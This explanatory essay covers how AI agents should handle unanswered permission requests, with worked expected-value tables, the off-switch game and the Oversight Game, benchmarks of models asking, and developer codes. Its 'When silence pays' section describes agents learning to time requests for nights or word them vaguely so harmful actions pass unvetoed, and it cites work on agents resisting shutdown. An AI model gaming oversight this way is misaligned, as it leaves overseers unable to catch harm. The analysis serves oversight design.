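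When a question has no correct answer, it helps to compare people with themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who said they checked more thoroughly than others didn't spend significantly more time checking. But when a participant rated herself more thorough than usual, she tended to have spent longer and run more tests. By the same logic, an expert who usually takes eight seconds and suddenly takes one second is a better candidate for a second look than an expert who always takes eight. Mitchell and colleagues propose another warning sign, which is that a reviewer's time doesn't increase when the agent's actions become more complex. This sign can identify a reviewer who has always been careless, which comparing her with her own past can't do.

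The objection therefore holds against a single time cutoff for everyone, unless the cutoff is too short for anyone to have read the question. It is much weaker when a fast answer only prompts a closer check and the developer weights each rater by her accuracy.

### When an AI answers for the rater

Raters can also let a chatbot do the evaluation. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly on Prolific, a website that recruits people for research studies. The study linked 712,930 submissions to the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. About 68% of the workers had used it for help with a study, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions. The 5% of these users who got help most often accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Judging by the paper's totals, even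 they had help with only about 5.5% of their own submissions.

About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't examine. Researchers paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and instructions that clearly forbade AI. The true rate of AI use may be higher than 1%, because about three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services more than once a month.

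How often participants use AI to write their answers seems to depend heavily on the platform. In a privacy survey run in the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) suspected under 10% of participants on Prolific, but over 80% on Mechanical Turk, of using AI for at least one written answer. They could not confirm this. Neither study covers the professional raters whom AI companies hire to compare replies.

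Common checks for low effort can miss AI-written answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers who collect written answers online. Of the 44 who had noticed AI-written answers, 28 had treated unusually fast completion as a sign. But Sehgal and colleagues found AI help more often in longer submissions, so a minimum time wouldn't necessarily catch it. Chatbots can also pass typical attention checks. Xu and Malkin found records of copying and pasting more useful. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* flagged raters who copied a post's text.

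AI answers can also distort the results of the Dawid–Skene method, because raters who use the same chatbot make the same mistakes. If three of five raters rely on a chatbot that favors long replies, they will keep agreeing with each other. The method may then classify those three as reliable and the other two, who read the replies themselves, as careless. If each rater independently uses the chatbot 1% of the time, most of the five answers will come from the chatbot for only about one pair in 100,000. If each uses it 80% of the time, that will happen for 94% of pairs, and a reward model trained on the results would mostly learn the chatbot's preferences.

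## What should an agent do when nobody answers?

An agent that has asked a question and heard nothing still has to decide what to do next, whereas a developer who gets no rating for one reply can learn from the ratings of other replies. If the coding assistant asks a programmer whether it may delete a folder of old test files and gets no answer for an hour, it can wait, ask her again, ask a colleague, do only work that she could undo, delete the folder, or drop the task.

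The right choice depends partly on what the agent lacks. It may find a missing fact, such as which of two folders the user meant, in the user's earlier messages. Searching those messages for permission won't help unless the user has already given it.

### Approval or veto

In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation, from a human doing everything to a computer that ignores the human. At the fifth level, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At the sixth, it carries out the suggestion unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. If the human doesn't answer, the computer therefore does nothing at the fifth level but goes ahead at the sixth.

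Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared approval, veto and manual control in an experiment published in 2002. Twelve people each supervised one, two or four simulated drones that were looking for targets. The software's advice was always right for some participants and right 95% of the time for others. Approval had some clear performance advantages over the other two. This is only weak evidence about AI agents, because the sample was small and the operators were watching a screen, whereas a programmer may be at lunch when her agent's deadline passes.

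### A worked decision

Suppose an action has a 98% chance of a benefit worth 10 and a 2% chance of a harm that costs 1,000. The overseer vetoes 90% of the harmful actions she sees and none of the harmless ones. Let s be the chance that she sees the request and considers it before the deadline. The average value of acting unless she vetoes is

0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × (1 − 0.9s) × 1,000 = 18s − 10.2

Doing nothing is worth zero, so acting after silence is better only if s is above 10.2 / 18, or about 57%.

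An approval rule gives different results, which depend on how often she bothers to say yes to actions she accepts:

| Chance that she sees it in time | Act unless she vetoes | Act only on a yes, if she always confirms | Act only on a yes, if she confirms half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −10.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | −1.2 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 57% | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| 100% | 7.8 | 7.8 | 3.9 |

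Each request the overseer never sees results in an average loss of 10.2 under the veto rule and no loss under the approval rule. At this level of risk, the veto rule is better only if the overseer sees most requests but often doesn't bother to confirm them.

The overseer also has to be good at spotting harm. If she vetoes less than 51% of the harmful actions she sees, acting after silence loses on average even if she sees every request. The paid testers in Anthropic's study of Claude Code blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so their silence would never justify this action. Yan measured a rate of 59.6% with fewer and plainer prompts, and at that rate s would have to be above 86% to justify acting after silence.

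The result depends heavily on the estimated risk. If the chance of harm is 0.5% instead of 2%, acting without asking anyone is worth about 5 on average, and the approval rule mostly delays useful work. Developers will rarely know such small probabilities to within a factor of four, so they have a reason to reduce the possible harm instead of relying on the estimate.

### Better options than acting

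An agent can reduce the harm from a mistake by choosing a version of the action that the person can undo. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of an agent that clears generated files out of a Downloads folder. It can delete a file permanently or move it to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days. If using the Trash reduces the harm from a mistake from 1,000 to 50, acting without a reply is worth 8.8 on average, compared with 7.8 for deleting the file permanently with an overseer who sees every request. But the user can undo the move only if she notices the mistake within 30 days, and some actions, such as sending an email, have no reversible version.

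Asking again helps if the second request has a separate chance of reaching her. If she has a 40% chance of seeing each of two independent requests, she has a 64% chance of seeing at least one, which is above the 57% threshold. If both go to an app she has muted, the second adds nothing. Repeated requests may also make her more likely to click without reading.

The agent could ask someone else who has the authority to decide, but only if the first person hasn't answered, not if they have refused. If three colleagues would each independently approve 10% of harmful actions, an agent that keeps asking until somebody says yes will get approval for 27% of them. An automated check can also stand in for an absent person. In Anthropic's study, Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of harmful actions. A check that did the same and blocked no harmless actions would make acting worth 7.6. But passing the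 check doesn't mean the user has given permission.

If none of these options works, the agent can drop the task and report what it left undone, because the user may otherwise assume it finished.

### When does silence count as consent?

An agent can lack permission to take an action even when the action is worth taking on average. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, Simmons (1979) examined when silence amounts to consent, as part of an argument about whether citizens have agreed to obey their governments. In his example, the chairman of a company's board announces that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and that attendance is mandatory. He asks for objections, and nobody speaks. Simmons concludes that the members have consented and are now obliged to attend.

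He sets five conditions for this, which also work as a test of an agent's time-out:

| Condition | A time-out that meets it | A time-out that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| The person knows that the situation calls for her consent | She has opened the request, which states what will happen | The request is in an unread email |
| She has a reasonable period to object and knows how | She has a working day and a clear "Keep the folder" button | She has 30 seconds during a meeting |
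| She knows when the period ends | The request states the deadline | The deadline appears only in the settings |
| Objecting is reasonably easy | It takes one click | She has to edit a configuration file |
| Objecting doesn't have extremely harmful consequences for her | The agent continues with other work | The agent shuts down a service that her business depends on |

The fifth condition rules out only serious threats. Simmons's examples include dismissal and imprisonment, and he says that nervousness about speaking to the chairman would not invalidate the members' consent. A programmer who would lose a few minutes by objecting is therefore still free to object.

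The first condition is the hardest for an agent to check. The chairman can see whether the board members are awake, but an agent may know only that it sent a message. Starting a time-out when the message is sent doesn't meet the condition by itself. Starting it when the recipient opens the request comes closer, although she may have opened it by accident.

Simmons also separates signs of consent from behavior that only suggests a person would have consented if asked. An agent might predict with 99% accuracy that the programmer would approve a deletion, which is good evidence about her attitude. But on Simmons's account she has not consented, because even silent consent has to be intentional. He criticizes John Locke's claim that people consent to a government just by traveling on its roads. A software license under which silence counts as approval has a similar weakness if the user never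 read it.

She could instead tell the agent in advance, "If I don't answer within an hour, do anything that I can undo." Her instruction then authorizes the action, so the agent doesn't have to interpret her silence. It still has to judge correctly which actions she can undo.

### The off-switch game

The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, is a mathematical model of why a robot might let a person stop it. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. If U is the action's value to her, and she always knows whether U is positive, the three choices are worth

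act immediately: E[U]

switch off: 0

let her decide: E[max(U, 0)]

Letting her decide is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be positive or negative. In the worked example, acting is worth −10.2, switching off is worth 0 and letting her decide is worth 9.8. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) sum up the insight by saying that a robot will allow intervention only if it is uncertain about its own goals and treats the person's decision as information about them. They also cite later work in which private information led even a well-aligned agent to resist shutdown.

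In the off-switch game, the robot can go ahead if the person doesn't stop it, because the model assumes that she is present and paying attention. If she is there only with probability s, letting her decide is worth 20s − 10.2. This is negative when s is below 51%, and the robot should then switch itself off. (The threshold is lower than 57% because this person never misses a harmful action.)

### The Oversight Game

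Overman and Bayati extend the off-switch game to a series of decisions. At each step, an existing AI system proposes an action, and a separate control layer chooses "play" or "ask". At the same moment, the human chooses "trust" or "oversee":

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | Proposed action runs | Proposed action runs |
| Agent asks | Proposed action runs | Human can replace the action or shut the system down |

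If the agent asks and the human chooses "trust", the proposed action runs without anyone examining it. Overman and Bayati have the agent and the human choose simultaneously because people can't monitor every decision in real time, so in practice they choose whether to oversee. On this reading, a person who is away from her desk has chosen "trust", and the model works like a veto rule in which silence lets the action through.

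Their main guarantee is that if switching from "ask" to "play" in one situation benefits the agent, the switch can't make the human worse off. It requires two conditions. First, the game must be a Markov potential game, which means that a single shared function, Φ, captures how each player's own choices change that player's payoff. The total values are then

agent's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the human's choices

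human's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the agent's choices

Second, the human's extra term must not fall when the agent stops asking. If the agent gains by stopping, Φ must have risen, because the agent's own extra term hasn't changed. The human then gains at least as much, because she gets the same rise in Φ and her extra term hasn't fallen.

A developer can meet both conditions by giving the agent and the human the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, questions and oversight. The guarantee is then true by definition. Overman and Bayati also prove that, if any combination of strategies is completely safe, one such combination requires the least oversight, and neither the agent nor the human can reduce that oversight further by safely changing only their own strategy.

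None of this ensures that an unanswered request is safe. In one of their tests, an unsafe action costs 50 and asking and overseeing cost 0.1 each. Consider a single step at which the proposed action would take the agent into lava:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

If the human always trusts, asking only lowers each player's payoff by 0.1, so the agent should stop asking. Both players then do better, as guaranteed, but the agent still enters the lava. If the agent never asks, the human has no reason to oversee. Neither can improve the result by changing strategy alone, so the two can remain stuck in this dangerous combination.

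In the tests, the two players found the safe combination. In the first test, the original system had learned a route through a grid before the researchers put lava across the route. When the agent asked and the simulated human oversaw, the game chose a random action that avoided the lava. During training, the share of unsafe actions fell from about 15% to zero, and both players went from intervening about 50% of the time to 28%. Because both began by intervening about half the time, they often tried asking and overseeing together, which probably helped them learn that combination.

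The second test used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant handles tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. One language model played the agent and another played the human, each with about 30 billion parameters. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the simulated human oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. These results show that two models with the same reward can learn when to coordinate, but not what happens with a real person who may be asleep. The researchers leave tests with people to future work.

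### Working while a question waits

An agent can often do useful work while it waits. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang and colleagues let agents search existing records or do other parts of the task while a question is unanswered, and withdraw the question if they find the answer.

Suppose that an agent has asked its question and has no other work left. While the person is busy, it should search again if

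q × (η + w / a) > c

where q is the chance that the next search succeeds, η is the cost of the person's time to answer, and w is the cost of each period of delay. The letter a stands for the chance that she is free in a given period, so 1/a is the average wait, and c is the cost of a search. In one of the paper's examples, she is free half the time, and the agent should stop after five failed searches. With the same costs but a person who is free only one period in ten, it should stop after seven.

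When an agent has other work to do, it can be better to ask sooner, because the person can answer while the agent does that work. In another example, adding one unit of other work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Letting the agent withdraw questions also raises that chance from 50% to 75%, but reduces the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55. A developer therefore shouldn't judge an agent only by how few questions it asks.

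When several agents share one person, the best question for her to answer first depends on all the others. Wang and colleagues propose a method that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In tests on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the method's average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum and 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking about the most urgent task.

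They also had language-model agents choose suppliers while a script played the human. When the human was rarely available and searching was expensive, the method cost an average of 11.2% less than a version in which each agent ignored the others' questions. That figure comes from only ten sets of tasks, with a standard deviation of 27.2%.

The model supports keeping questions open and working around them. It can't show when an agent should act without an answer, because its agents never act on a guess. It also assumes that every answer is correct. Wang and colleagues suggest adding guesses that the agent may later have to correct. An agent could then weigh having to redo work against waiting.

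### Do agents ask in the first place?

A rule for unanswered requests only matters if the agent makes the request. Pochampally tested whether models would ask, using 156 short scenarios, each with a user's instruction and one proposed action. Many of the scenarios came in pairs that differed in one feature. Ten models each judged every scenario five times, choosing whether to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse.

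When the instruction no longer covered the proposed action, the models chose to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often. Making the action irreversible lowered that rate by 17 to 63 points, depending on the model. The second result is less certain because 13 of the 24 pairs that varied reversibility or the stakes also changed something else.

The models then had to carry out 48 of the tasks with simulated tools, and all ten asked the user less often than when they had judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause is unclear because the two tests differed in several ways, including that the second didn't show the proposed action or mention permission. Still, a developer who only asks a model whether it would check with the user may greatly overestimate how often it does.

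An agent may get a reply that doesn't answer its question. In the second test, Pochampally always replied to the model's questions with "Yes, go ahead with that action." After simple permission questions, the model used the proposed tool in 117 of 120 cases. After questions about timing, it did so only a third of the time, probably because "yes" doesn't tell an agent when to act.

Every question in the benchmark got a reply, so it doesn't show how models handle silence. However, three of the models were also given written rules for when to act and when to ask, and they averaged at least 97% accuracy across the two kinds of case. This suggests that developers should write down their time-out rules instead of leaving models to work them out.

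### When silence pays

Under a veto rule, an agent that earns reward for finishing tasks can gain when nobody looks at its requests. Suppose that the overseer in the worked example has an 80% chance of seeing a request sent during the day and a 10% chance at night. The chance that a harmful action goes ahead is then:

| Rule | Request sent by day | Request sent at night |
|---|---|---|
| Act unless she vetoes | 28% | 91% |
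| Act only on a yes, if she always confirms | 8% | 1% |

Training could therefore favor asking at night under the veto rule, even if nobody intended it. Under the approval rule, it would favor asking when she is around.

The appendix to *The Oversight Game* contains a version that makes this incentive explicit. The human's only way to intervene is to shut the system down, and asking costs the agent

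chance that the human oversees × value of the action to the agent

Suppose the action is worth 10 points to the agent. Asking lowers its expected gain by 9 points if the chance of oversight is 90%, but by only 0.5 if the chance is 5%. If a developer tries to encourage questions by rewarding each one with a point, the agent does best by asking only when the chance of oversight is below 10%. Overman and Bayati's guarantee can cover this version, but they assume the action is worth at least as much to the human as to the agent. That excludes the most worrying case, in which the agent gains from something that harms the human.

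Vague wording can also make harmful actions more likely to go ahead under either rule. If a request says "routine cleanup" instead of "permanently delete the only copy", she might veto only 40% of the harmful actions she sees. The share of harmful actions that go ahead during the day would then rise from 28% to 68% under the veto rule and from 8% to 48% under the approval rule.

Requiring a yes therefore removes the reward for bad timing but not for bad wording. Developers have several other remedies:

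1. They can make the default independent of the agent's timing. The software, not the agent, would control the countdown, start it when the person opens the request, and count only her working hours. A request sent at 3 a.m. would then gain nothing.
2. They can have separate software write the request from the action itself. This limits misleading descriptions, but the software has to explain what the action does, because a raw command may tell her little.
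3. They can give the agent no reward for actions that run after silence. The software must then also block the agent from acting without asking, or training could favor skipping the question.
4. They can review a random sample of those actions later and penalize harmful ones. If a harmful action earns the agent 10 points, reviewers check 5% of actions, and they recognize harm 90% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 222 points to remove the gain.

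Waiting for someone to answer is the most direct response to silence, but it can delay urgent work for a whole weekend. A company that needs faster decisions could pay someone to be on call. Reviewing actions afterwards is a poor substitute for prior approval when the harm is irreversible, although reviews can show whether unanswered requests cluster at particular times.

### What developers tell their models

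Microsoft AI published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026, which should guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft puts human control above finishing a task. A model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. If an action requires approval and nobody gives it, the agent should therefore leave the action undone, even if the whole task fails.

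Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude gives more weight to the drawbacks of waiting. It encourages Claude to keep working productively during long tasks, for example by making choices that people can easily see and reverse. It also calls for special caution before destructive actions, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. Like Microsoft's draft, it favors reporting that the task can't be done as specified over getting around a safeguard.

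In the first draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, from May 2024, the model's default was not to ask clarifying questions when a developer marked a setting as non-interactive. This prevents a program from stalling on a question that nobody will read, but the model then has to guess any missing details. Guessing may be acceptable when choosing the format of a summary, but much less so when choosing which folder to delete.

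Technical standards can set defaults too. The Agent Client Protocol requires agents to treat any unrecognized response as a cancellation. This is cautious, because a software error can't be mistaken for permission. A developer could apply the same principle to time-outs by logging "no answer" separately from "yes" and "no", and letting the agent continue only with work the user has already authorized.
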